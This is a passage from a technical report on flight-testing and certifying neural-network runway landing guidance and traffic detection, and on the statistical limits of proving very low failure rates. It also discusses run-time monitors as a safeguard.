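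They also ask how to assign a network a failure probability like that of an ordinary sensor. The vote requires this figure, and the 0.001 in the example was assumed. A manufacturer can estimate how often a sensor breaks by running many copies of it for a long time. Running many copies of a network on the same pictures would reveal nothing new because each copy gives the same answers. The network's error rate also depends on the runways and weather it encounters.

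## Visual landing and traffic detection in flight tests

The runway-alignment system has not been built, but engineers have flown a camera system that guides a pilot to a runway in the minutes before touchdown. Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine-learned flight software, built that system and another that detects nearby aircraft. It studied the landing system with the FAA and the traffic system with EASA, and both projects ended in 2021. The results are old, but the flight record is still useful because it includes failures and their causes.

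### From a camera picture to landing guidance

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the landing system. It is meant for small aircraft in daylight and clear weather, from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway. It works in five steps.

1. A 12-megapixel camera takes six pictures a second.
2. A neural network, the detector, looks for runways in the whole picture, and conventional software tracks each one from picture to picture.
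3. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the software cuts out the area around it, resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it to another network, the extractor. The extractor outputs six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the picture, such as the angle between its sides, and estimates how uncertain they are.
4. A formula combines the six numbers with the runway's width, taken from a database, to give the camera's position and orientation relative to the runway.
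5. A Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against a prediction from the aircraft's earlier motion, smooths the result. The cockpit display then shows how far the aircraft is from the desired descent path.

This design makes the extractor easy to check by eye, because the software can draw its six numbers on the picture as lines. If the lines lie along the runway's edges and the runway width is right, the position is also right. The formula needs the width because a narrow runway nearby looks like a wide one farther away. If the database lists a 32-metre runway as 30 metres wide, an aircraft 2,000 metres away and 105 metres up will appear to be 1,875 metres away and 98 metres up. Its descent angle will still be correct, because it depends on the ratio of height to distance.

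Balduzzi and colleagues classify wrong guidance given without a warning as a major failure condition if a pilot is looking out of the window, and as catastrophic if the system is steering an aircraft with no pilot. They assign the guidance function DAL C in the first case and DAL A in the second.

### Two flights in Florida

On 31 March 2021 a pilot flew a Cessna 182 with the camera under its right wing, while FAA staff observed. The two flights included 18 approaches, plus a landing at Melbourne at the end of each flight.

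| Runway | Approaches to it in the training data | Test approaches | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Midday, clear; hard turns in two | Guidance in all four, but the system lost the runway for a few seconds in the hard turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Midday, clear | Guidance in two, none in two |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | 1 | Midday, steep 8-degree descent | Guidance |
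| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Low sun and severe glare | Guidance in all three, with distance and altitude slightly too low in the first |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Around and after sunset | Guidance began later as the light faded, at 1.4 nautical miles at first but always above 1 |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | 1 | Near dark | The detector found no runway |

At Vero Beach 12L, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never settled on the right one. Its uncertainty estimate was very high, so it gave no guidance, which is much better than confident guidance to the wrong runway. The distance error on 12R came from a slightly wrong runway width in the database, as in the example above. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like the ends of a runway.

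AVweb (2022) called the tests a success on both trained and untrained runways, but the system gave guidance on only five of the seven approaches to untrained ones. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the guidance in the evening as useful even when the runway was barely visible, but the FAA pilots said the system failed to detect a runway they could see. The camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so its pictures were darker than the pilots' view.

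The last approaches were outside the ODD, which requires the sun to be at least 5 degrees above the horizon. Giving no guidance is acceptable outside the ODD, but on the final landing the system gave none only because the detector found nothing. The engineers had switched off the unfinished monitor that should reject unsuitable pictures. Later, a monitor for the extractor clearly separated false detections collected in flight from real runways, but it also rejected some runways that were very near, very far or hard to see.

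The GPS reference limits how precisely the tests could measure accuracy. The engineers compared the guidance with GPS, which they assumed to be accurate to 10 metres, and corrected the GPS track with the altitude at touchdown. On the first approach, the two agreed within 0.3 degrees most of the way. The system measures vertical deviation as an angle from a point 1 kilometre beyond the start of the runway, so a 10-metre height error amounts to 0.12 degrees when the aircraft is 2 nautical miles out and 0.37 degrees when it is 0.3 nautical miles out. Close to the runway, GPS of this quality can't confirm agreement much finer than the 0.3 degrees observed. Confirming closer agreement would require a better reference, such as GPS corrected by a ground station.

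The flights also provide no evidence about performance in rain, snow or other seasons, and the evaluation stopped 0.3 nautical miles before the runway. The guidance went only to displays, so the flights did not test whether an autopilot following it would amplify its errors. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) uses one undetected runway in 10,000 approaches as an illustrative limit, and 18 approaches are too few to test a rate that low.

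### Looking for other aircraft

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024; first published in 2021) studies assurance methods, using Daedalean's traffic detector as the example. TCAS relies on equipment in the other aircraft, but a camera can also detect aircraft without that equipment.

The system masks out any part of its own aircraft visible in the image and cuts the rest into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A network searches each tile and draws a box around each apparent aircraft, with a category and a confidence score. A conventional tracker removes the effect of the camera aircraft's own motion and links the boxes over time. A new detection starts a tentative track, which the system reports only after further detections confirm it. If the network then misses the target in a few images, the tracker extrapolates the target's position,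 and it deletes the track if no more detections arrive. The output, which includes the target's relative position, size and time to collision, goes to a detect-and-avoid system. That system merges the output with TCAS data and passes the result to the pilot's display or, in an autonomous aircraft, to the flight computer.

A tester can derive several trials from the operating limits and interfaces the study describes. A picture of 4,290 by 2,800 pixels needs at least 54 tiles, so one trial should place a small aircraft across the border between two tiles. In the pilot's version, a small picture of each target lets the crew check it by eye. One development picture printed in the study shows several aircraft correctly boxed, along with some false detections. In the autonomous version, nobody looks at the pictures, and the flight computer has to react to a status signal if poor light degrades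 the detector.

Ground truth is also harder to measure for traffic detection than for landing. A runway's position is known in advance, but an encounter test needs accurate, synchronised position records from both aircraft. If both fly towards each other at 60 metres per second, a half-second difference between their clocks makes the recorded separation wrong by 30 metres. An aircraft without such a record, which is the kind the camera is meant to find, can be included in the test only if somebody labels it in the images.

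### Familiar, unfamiliar and synthetic runways

Daedalean's engineers used more than 200,000 hand-labelled real pictures from 14 airports and 30,000 synthetic ones. They made the synthetic pictures by building three-dimensional scenes from aerial photographs and terrain data, then rendering runways under chosen weather and sun positions. Each rendered picture comes with an exact label, whereas a person takes about 20 seconds to label a real one and sometimes gets it wrong. One of the extractor's worst apparent errors was a correct output scored against a wrong label.

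The next table gives example results from one stage of training for one of the six numbers, the distance in the picture from the start of the runway to the point where its sides would meet. The last column gives the share of errors no larger than the standard deviation the network predicted. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the predicted standard deviations are accurate, this share should be about 68 per cent.

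| Validation pictures | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile (pixels) | Within stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.8 | 7.1 | 87% |
| Real, picked at random from the same flights as the training data | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Whole approaches kept out of training, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Whole approaches kept out of training, Buochs (Switzerland) | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
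| Whole approaches kept out of training, Brno (Czech Republic) | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways kept out of training entirely | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

Some of the randomly picked pictures were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training picture, so the second row is weak evidence of how the network would perform on new flights. The last row matters most to a pilot arriving somewhere new. The median error there is 11 times that of the randomly picked pictures, and the network is far too confident. This overconfidence does further harm because the Kalman filter gives more weight to measurements with lower estimated uncertainty. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised some features of the training runways and needed more varied data, a simpler design or stronger alterations of the training pictures.

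The low synthetic error doesn't show that the network can apply what it learned from synthetic pictures to real ones, because it trained on both. To measure transfer, an engineer would train one network only on synthetic pictures and another only on real ones, then test both on real runways that neither had seen. To learn more about the cause of any gap, the engineer could take a recorded approach, render the same positions under the same sun, and compare the network's errors on each real picture and its rendered match. If the errors are larger on the real pictures only at long range, for instance, the renderer may be drawing distant runways too sharply. Durand and colleagues likewise want developers to validate any simulator through flight tests.

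Synthetic images remain hard to avoid because some parts of the ODD are dangerous to fly. When Balduzzi and colleagues divided three position parameters into ten intervals each, their data covered about 700 of the 1,000 resulting cells. The empty cells included steep approaches far to one side of the runway. Flight tests can check the simulator at the edge of the dangerous regions, but the evidence from inside them will come mostly from the simulator.

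Altering real pictures also has side effects. The engineers rotated training pictures at random, which made the data more varied but less like real approaches, where aircraft usually fly with their wings level. The extractor then showed a slight vertical bias on level pictures.

### What the bench can catch before the flight

The prototype lost the runway in hard turns because its computer was slow, not because the networks were inaccurate. The detector ran only once every 1.4 seconds, or about every eight pictures. Between runs, the software estimated the runway's position in the picture from the camera's rotation, and a hard turn could make that estimate fail. Replaying the recording on an office computer, with as much time as the detector needed, would have hidden the problem.

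A hardware-in-the-loop test could have exposed it without a flight. Engineers put the actual flight computer on a bench and feed it recorded or simulated pictures at the rate the camera would deliver them, along with its other inputs. They can then add delays, drop pictures or load the processor with other tasks. If they connect the output to a simulated aircraft, the test is also closed-loop, and they can try guidance errors that would be too dangerous to follow in the air.

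Feeding images directly into the computer bypasses the camera. Pointing the camera at a screen tests the lens and sensor too, but no ordinary screen is as bright as the sun and the bench doesn't reproduce a wing's vibration, so several effects still have to be tested in flight.

Vibration blurs the camera's picture, and the longer exposures needed in dim light make the blur worse. Suppose each pixel covers 0.02 degrees, so that a 23-metre-wide runway 2 nautical miles away is about 18 pixels wide. If vibration turns the camera at 10 degrees per second, a 5-millisecond exposure smears the picture by 2.5 pixels. Quadrupling the exposure would help at dusk but would increase the smear to 10 pixels, more than half the runway's width. A simulator that renders each picture as a single instant would show the benefit of the longer exposure but not the added smear.

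Dirt on the lens affects the two systems differently. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred small squares of runway pictures one at a time and found the extractor most sensitive at the runway's corners and lines and at the horizon. A smear might therefore do no harm until the runway moves behind it. In the traffic detector's pictures, a speck stays in the same place, but so does a distant aircraft on a collision course if both aircraft fly straight, so a filter that discards everything stationary would remove the most dangerous traffic. The tracker can tell the speck from the other aircraft only when its own aircraft turns, because the other aircraft then shifts in the picture and the speck does not.

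Calibration can drift as mounts loosen and lenses warm up. A one-degree slip in the camera mount steered the taxiing aircraft to one side. In principle, such a slip should not affect the landing system's position estimate, because the formula works out where the camera is from the runway's shape, but it would make the estimate of the aircraft's orientation wrong. A change in the lens's focal length would affect the position estimate, because a runway that looks 1 per cent larger also seems about 1 per cent nearer. Comparing calibrations before and after a series of hot and cold flights would show how often the system needs recalibrating.

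### The same model on another processor

Moving a network to flight hardware can change its outputs, so engineers have to check the converted version. The landing system's engineers converted the trained networks with the Apache TVM compiler. They didn't need to remove connections or store the weights less precisely, which are the steps most likely to change the outputs.

Balduzzi and colleagues' method runs the training, validation and test data through the converted model on its operational hardware and checks for significant differences from the original model. They argue that this reduces the need to prove that the training software and the conversion are correct, because the evidence of good performance then applies directly to the model that flies. The argument holds only for properties that the data test. Their prototype ran on a commercial graphics processor instead of production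 hardware, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the comparison on the final computer.

As with the cruise adviser, an average over the data set is too coarse for this check. A stricter comparison has four parts:

- Subtract the two models' outputs for each picture and examine the largest differences.
- Convert those differences into metres and degrees, since a small change in the angle between distant runway sides can move the estimated position a long way.
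- Replay whole approaches and compare when each version gains or loses the runway. If the detector needs a confidence of 0.5, a rounding change from 0.501 to 0.499 removes a detection.
- Run the same pictures several times under full load, because a parallel processor may add numbers in a different order each time, and check the timing as well as the answers.

### From single pictures to steady guidance

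The tracker can make a network dependable even if the network misses the runway in one picture out of ten. The tracker reports a runway only after several detections in a row and drops it only after several misses in a row. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that with a miss rate of 5 per cent and a rule of five detections, it takes just under a second on average to report a runway.

They also calculate how likely the tracker is to lose a runway over five minutes, or 1,800 pictures. If misses are independent and have probability p, the chance of at least one run of n misses among N pictures is roughly N(1 − p)pⁿ, provided the result is small. At p = 0.1, this gives 1.6 per cent if the tracker drops the runway after five misses in a row, and about 1.6 in 10 million if it drops it after ten. Waiting for ten means the aircraft may fly on an extrapolated position for 1.7 seconds, or about 55 metres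 at 65 knots.

The calculation assumes that misses are independent. The table below keeps the miss rate at 10 per cent but makes misses cluster, so each miss makes a miss on the next picture more likely.

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Expected losses in 5 minutes, dropping after 5 misses | Expected losses in 5 minutes, dropping after 10 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 0.016 | 0.00000016 |
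| 50% | 5.6 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 15 | 4.8 |

At 80 per cent, the tracker that should almost never lose the runway loses it about once a minute. Testers can't distinguish these cases by the miss rate alone, so they also need to know how many misses occur in a row in recorded flights.

Position errors also cluster. On approaches in the training data, the extractor's errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 pictures, and errors in one of the six numbers stayed correlated for six seconds on a Swiss approach. Averaging 12 pictures, or two seconds' worth, would cut independent errors to 29 per cent of their original size. If the correlation lasts three seconds and fades steadily, the same averaging cuts errors only to about 82 per cent. The Kalman filter assumes independent errors, so its uncertainty estimates will be too low. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge the correlation and suggest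 filters designed for it. The correlation also weakens any statistics based on the number of pictures.

They simulate the end of the chain to turn errors on single pictures into a figure for the whole system. They choose a flight path, calculate the six correct numbers for each moment, add random errors like the network's, and run the results through the formula and the filter. This requires no pictures, so simulating thousands of approaches would take very little computation. They show two paths with 20 runs each. Without filtering, the position was very noisy, especially on a curved path, and the Kalman filter removed the large outliers.

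That result is too favourable for two reasons. The simulation drew an independent error for every picture. Balduzzi and colleagues also left one runway out of the error data because its errors were consistently to one side and would have shifted the estimated descent path. A filter can't remove a constant bias, so the omitted errors are the most likely to reach the pilot's display. A harsher simulation would replay whole sequences of errors from real approaches, including those from the worst runway.

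Trackers have a similar weakness with false detections that persist from picture to picture. Five false detections at random places in the picture will almost never line up. But the river with two bridges stayed where it was and kept looking like a runway, so each new detection raised the tracker's confidence. Balduzzi and colleagues say the false detections in the flight tests were of real objects like this one. More filtering would not have prevented them, but better training data or a check against the runway database might have.

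### Since 2021

When Daedalean finished the EASA study, its chief executive, Luuk van Dijk, told Aviation Today that the company had "enough to file a real application for a real system". But neither project was such an application, and Daedalean itself describes both as "pre-work" for certification. The FAA report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy and does not endorse any product. The two projects do not show whether a later version of either system had been approved, put into service or abandoned by 2026.

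Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* describes work on a larger aircraft for ATTOL, an Airbus project that equipped a test airliner with sensors and computers and aimed to train it to find the runway by camera. The severity of a possible failure matters for airliners too. If the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard keeps its limit of DAL C, it could be used for a landing adviser like Daedalean's but not for a version that lands an aircraft without a pilot.

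## What a finite number of tests can prove

Eighteen approaches is a small sample for a landing system, but even millions would leave almost every possible picture untried. The public taxiing network receives only 128 pixels. If each pixel can take 256 levels of grey, the number of possible pictures is

256¹²⁸ = 2¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸.

That number alone doesn't make testing hopeless, because almost all of these pictures are random speckle that no camera would ever take. In their 2025 review of collision avoidance, Katz and colleagues put worldwide jet traffic at more than 75 million flight hours a year. If every jet carried a camera that took six pictures a second, the cameras would take about 1.6 trillion pictures a year. A network that handled the pictures from those cameras correctly would be safe, however badly it handled all other pictures.

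Testers can't list all those pictures in advance, but they can sample them. The precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population, which is why pollsters need about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one. How much testing can prove depends on how rare the failures have to be and how closely the tests resemble service.

### Hours without a failure

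Suppose a function fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it gets through T hours of testing without a failure is e^(−λT). For that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, the test must last at least

T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

| Failure rate to rule out | Hours needed with no failure | Hours needed with one failure | No-failure test in aircraft-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 per hour | 300,000 | 474,000 | 34 |
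| 1 in 10 million per hour | 30 million | 47 million | 3,420 |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 342,000 |

The usual limit for a catastrophic failure condition on a large aircraft is one in a billion per hour. Flight testing can't demonstrate that rate, because it would take 3 billion hours, and all the world's jets together would need 40 years to fly that long at today's traffic. A rate of one in 100,000 per hour is feasible to test, since a hundred aircraft each flying 1,000 hours a year would complete the test in three years.

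### Two papers from 1993

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), examined the obvious ways to shorten such a test. The requirement was a failure probability of at most one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. One unit that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and each unit would need its own varied inputs.

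In reliability growth modeling, engineers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. Extrapolation is even less reliable for a neural network, because retraining it on a failed example also changes its outputs on other inputs.

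Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on whether redundant versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written versions, each of which fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent and the program runs once a second, the chance that a vote among the versions fails in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

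Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure at either rate, so it couldn't settle which rate is right. In an earlier experiment cited by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that joint failures were far more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. Tests on the runway-alignment system's three cameras could similarly reveal that the cameras share a large fraction of their errors, but they could not show that the fraction was small enough for a catastrophic failure condition.

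Butler and Finelli found that the problem doesn't arise for systems that receive inputs far less often than a computer can test them. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test takes 1.3 years. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way saves no time. The cruise adviser is much closer to the one-input-a-day system. If it gives new advice every five minutes and each test takes a millisecond, one processor could run the equivalent of 3 billion flight hours in about 14 months.

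Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, similarly found that arguments from testing, reliability growth, redundancy and good engineering practice each became inadequate as the requirement became stricter. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these still often fell short by several orders of magnitude. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they object to later writers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

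They also note that faster computers have shifted the doubt from whether enough hours can be run to whether the simulator and the test oracle are correct. Ten thousand processors that each simulate encounters at 100 times real speed would complete 3 billion hours in about four months, though they would need 34 years if each had to render camera pictures in real time. If engineers think there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulator draws wet runways in a way that hides a failure, running more hours in the same simulator won't reduce that chance.

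### Why software standards do not ask for a measured rate

Aviation assigns software a development assurance level instead of a failure rate that would be impossible to test. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development measurements because its writers did not trust the results of the available methods, according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

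In Littlewood and Strigini's blunt summary, the earlier DO-178B requires a very low failure probability that nobody can prove, so certification uses some other, insufficient method. Some readers called this a caricature. Others took it as a defence of the standard, since nobody can be blamed for not doing the impossible. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between two sets of engineering practices still means judging which would lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability. They also complain that nobody had collected good evidence of how well the recommended practices work.

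The case for ignoring failure rates is weaker for a learned component than for ordinary software. Programmers try to remove every known error and may succeed, but developers of a camera network usually accept that it will be badly wrong on some pictures. If that happens once in 1,000 pictures, they can measure the rate with a moderate number of tests. It is harder to get from the component's error rate to a rate for the aircraft that is too low to measure.

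### What earlier confidence can add

The 95 per cent in the zero-failure calculation means that a function with the stated failure rate, or a worse one, would fail the test at least 95 per cent of the time. This is different from the probability that this particular function is good enough, which Bayesian methods calculate by combining the test results with what an assessor believed beforehand, perhaps because of careful development or experience with similar systems.

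Few assessors could justify a belief about every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference asks them for much less, then assumes the worst about the rest. In the basic version described by Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the assessor states a confidence θ that the developers have met a target rate ε, which is stricter than the required limit b. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement gives probability θ to a rate of exactly ε and the remaining probability to a rate just above b. After T hours without a failure, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

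θ / (θ + (1 − θ)·e^(−(b − ε)T)).

The next table starts from 90 per cent confidence in a target ten times stricter than the limit.

| Failure-free hours | Confidence in 1 in 100,000 per hour | Confidence in 1 in a billion per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 10,000 | 90.8% | 90.0% |
| 300,000 | 99.3% | 90.0% |
| 3 billion | Almost 100% | 99.3% |

For the moderate limit, 83,000 hours of testing are enough to raise the assessor's confidence from 90 to 95 per cent. For the strict limit of one in a billion, no practical amount of testing raises it above the initial 90 per cent. A claim to meet the strict limit therefore depends on the reasons for that initial confidence, and there is little experience with a new kind of learned component to support such a figure.

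Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that good development practice is better evidence that software has no faults than that it fails at some tiny rate. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that a program has no faults can be at least 90 per cent sure that it will never fail because of one, however many aircraft carry it. This reasoning helps with a small network if someone has proved the relevant behaviour, but not with single pictures from a camera network that has already failed on some of its test pictures. For that network, the assessor would have to argue that the whole system never lets such an error take the aircraft off the runway.

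All these calculations treat test hours or runs as independent. Salako and Zhao drop this assumption and find that in some situations a test with no failures gives less confidence than a test with a few. As an extreme case, suppose conditions never change during the test, so a system that has succeeded once is certain to go on succeeding. A thousand successes are then no more evidence than one, while a few isolated failures would at least show that conditions do change. They also find that if the assessor starts with too little confidence, good test results will eventually lower it, so the testing is futile.

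### A limit on the average error

Developers usually report an average error over a test set, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit on how far that average can be from the true one. Let each picture's error lie between 0 and 1, and let n be the number of independent test pictures, drawn as service would draw them. The probability that the measured average differs from the true average by ε or more is at most

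2e^(−2nε²).

An accuracy of 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence requires n to be ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.001²), or about 1.8 million. Making the estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many pictures. If the distance error can't exceed 10 metres, an accuracy of 0.001 corresponds to 1 centimetre. The public taxiing test sets have about 6,600 pictures each, which would give an accuracy of 17 centimetres if the pictures were independent.

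Hoeffding's inequality holds for any network and any number of possible pictures, so the 10³⁰⁸ doesn't appear in it. Because it is so general, it requires many test pictures. If a tester counts only passes and failures and sees no failures, about 3,000 independent pictures are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more because it covers the case where errors are spread as widely as possible. It also limits only the average error, so a few errors can be very large even when the average is small.

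The 1.8 million pictures must be independent, but pictures from a single flight are not. In the flight-tested landing system, errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 pictures. If the correlation fades steadily over that time, 18 successive pictures provide about as much information as one independent picture. The test then needs about 33 million pictures, or 1,500 hours of recording instead of 85. Even this figure is too low, because some errors last for a whole approach or are specific to one runway. If each of the 14 airports in that system's data counts as a single sample, the estimate is accurate at best to within 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

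An incomplete ODD causes a different kind of error. If a share η of the pictures met in service come from conditions missing from the tests, the measured average error can differ from the true one by up to η, however many pictures the tester uses. Suppose a network has an average error of 0.01 on dry runways and 0.2 on wet ones, and one landing in ten is on a wet runway. The true average is 0.029. A tester who uses only dry runways will measure about 0.01, and adding more pictures of dry runways will only make that measurement more precise. This kind of error is guaranteed to stay below 0.001 only if untested conditions account for less than a thousandth of the pictures met in service.

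Conditions can also change after the test. The taxiing network trained on all four kinds of light had an average loss of about 3.2 by day and 15.7 at night. An operator that moves from 10 per cent night flights to 50 per cent would raise the overall loss from 4.5 to 9.5, even though the network is unchanged. The tester can guard against this by giving a separate limit for each condition, but every condition then needs its own large sample.

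Developers can also break the assumptions by using the test set to choose the network. If they try 1,000 candidates on the same pictures and keep the best, its score is partly luck. The inequality requires about 5.3 million pictures, instead of 1.8 million, to cover all 1,000 candidates at once.

### Making rare conditions common

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed by making dangerous conditions more common in simulation than in service, then correcting for the change. Suppose a landing network can fail only when a wet runway and a low sun occur together, which happens in 1 landing in 100,000, and it then fails 20 per cent of the time. Its failure probability is 2 in a million per landing, so ten thousand ordinary simulated landings would probably show no failures.

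The tester instead gives half of the 10,000 landings a wet runway and a low sun. About 1,000 of those 5,000 landings fail. Each counts with a weight equal to the real probability of the conditions divided by the simulated one, 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimate is

1,000 × 0.00002 / 10,000 = 0.000002,

which is correct to within about 3 per cent. Ordinary simulation would need more than 500 million landings for the same precision.

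The precision depends on knowing where the failures are. The other 5,000 landings, in ordinary conditions, had no failures, which rules out only a failure rate above about 6 in 10,000, or 300 times the estimate. A single failure among them would carry a weight of 2 and raise the estimate a hundredfold. The tester also needs to know how often the dangerous conditions really occur. If they occur in 1 landing in 10,000, the estimate is ten times too low. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) likewise lists validated simulation models among the typical requirements of such methods.

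A failure search such as adaptive stress testing usually has no such weights, because it is designed to find a failure rather than estimate a rate. If 5,000 random landings produce no failures, the tester can rule out a failure rate above 6 in 10,000, but a search that finds none in 5,000 runs gives no comparable limit. Every run may have tested crosswinds when the system fails in low sun.

### Coverage, proof and less ambitious claims

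Covering the ODD protects against that kind of gap, because a tester who divides the ODD into cells can see which cells have no tests. But one successful test is very weak evidence about a cell. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent or more in a cell at 95 per cent confidence takes 299 independent successes, so 1,000 cells would need about 300,000 tests. Ten parameters at ten levels each produce 10 billion cells. A few hundred well-chosen tests can include every combination of any two parameters, but they can miss a failure that occurs only with low sun, a wet runway and worn paint together. Someone also has to check that the ODD has no missing parameters. Agogino and colleagues count coverage among the evidence a learned component needs, but leave open how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality.

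A formal proof covers every input in a region and can reduce the testing needed outside it. Suppose analysts prove that a small network is safe in conditions that make up 99.9 per cent of flight time. To show that the overall failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, testers then need to show only that the rate in the remaining conditions is below one in a million per hour. That takes 3 million hours in those conditions, which a fast simulator could supply. Engineers still have to check the property, the flight processor's arithmetic, and whether the remaining conditions make up only 0.1 per cent of flight time. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

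Developers can also avoid the strictest requirement by choosing a less critical function. On a large aircraft, the usual limit for a major failure condition is one in 100,000 per hour, which requires 300,000 test hours without a failure. The FAA (2024) favours this route in its principles for AI safety, which include working incrementally, learning from experience and using the "safety continuum", the idea that the required assurance should rise with the risk. Developers then need to test the reason the function is less critical. Wrong landing guidance is a major failure condition only if the pilot looks out of the window and notices the error. If pilots miss one wrong indication in ten, a simulator study with 30 crews would probably reveal it, but showing that they miss fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a miss.

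### A monitor and a fallback

In run-time assurance, a simpler function monitors the learned component and switches to a safe alternative if something goes wrong. Mistakes that no test has found are then tolerable, as long as the monitor catches them in time. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of monitor by what they watch. The table's last column adds the tests that each kind seems to need.

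| What the monitor watches | What it looks for | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The component's inputs | Inputs on which the network is known to perform badly | Whether it rejects the pictures on which the network is actually wrong |
| The network's internal values | Patterns linked to errors or low confidence | Whether the link holds for new pictures and on the flight processor |
| The outputs | Values that are out of bounds or inconsistent | Slow drifts and wrong values that look plausible |
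| The aircraft's state | A breach of a safety limit, such as position on the runway | Whether enough time remains to recover |

Collins Aerospace demonstrated the idea on a camera network that guides a taxiing aircraft. Three conventional monitors separately estimated the distance from the centreline, using satellite navigation, image processing and inertial sensors. The system relied on whichever estimate had the highest confidence and commanded the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so the aircraft doesn't have to stop on the runway as often. To provoke errors, the engineers trained one network only on morning pictures and ran it at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon pictures and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

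Such a demonstration shows that the mechanism can work, but a manufacturer needs to know how often it fails. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error in 1 landing in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 per cent of those errors. Together they fail in 1 landing in 100,000. To show that the monitor misses no more than 1 per cent, testers need it to catch 299 dangerous errors without missing any. At 1 error per 1,000 landings, that would take about 300,000 landings. A deliberately bad network makes errors much more often, but they may be easier to catch than the rare errors of a good one.

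Another calculation does not require measuring the monitor's miss rate. It comes from work by Bev Littlewood and John Rushby on systems with one complex channel and one simple enough that it may be perfect. If the simple channel is perfect, it never fails. If it is imperfect, the assessor assumes the worst case, that it fails every time the complex channel does. The probability of system failure is then at most the failure probability of the complex channel multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. If each of these is 1 in 1,000, the upper limit is 1 in a million. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* stresses that any engineer can do this arithmetic.

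The hard part is justifying the numbers. A few thousand tests could support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for the network, but the figure for the monitor would have to come from proof and careful development. "Perfect" has to cover the monitor's sensors, its switching logic and the fallback as well as its program. It also has to mean perfect for the job, because a flawless program with the wrong runway width in its database would still pass bad guidance. The two figures can't simply be multiplied if both depend on the same mistaken assumption, such as that the aircraft will never land on an unmarked runway.

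Even simple monitors have limits that depend on time. The inertial monitor in the Collins design starts from the last good position and adds up measured accelerations. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared makes its position wrong by half a metre after 10 seconds and 4.5 metres after 30. Testers therefore need to cut off the other two monitors for increasing lengths of time. They also have to count false alarms, because a false alarm could stop the aircraft on a runway in front of another that is landing. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback might be to climb away from the runway or hand over to the pilot, and that fallback needs its own tests.

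Cofer asks whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because satellite navigation provides another measure of position. But it's hard to think of a simple monitor that would catch a camera system's failure to detect an aircraft without a transponder, since detecting such aircraft is the task the network was built for. AVSI, an aerospace industry research cooperative, has also said it is an open question whether such architectures work for every use of machine learning, including very complex ones.

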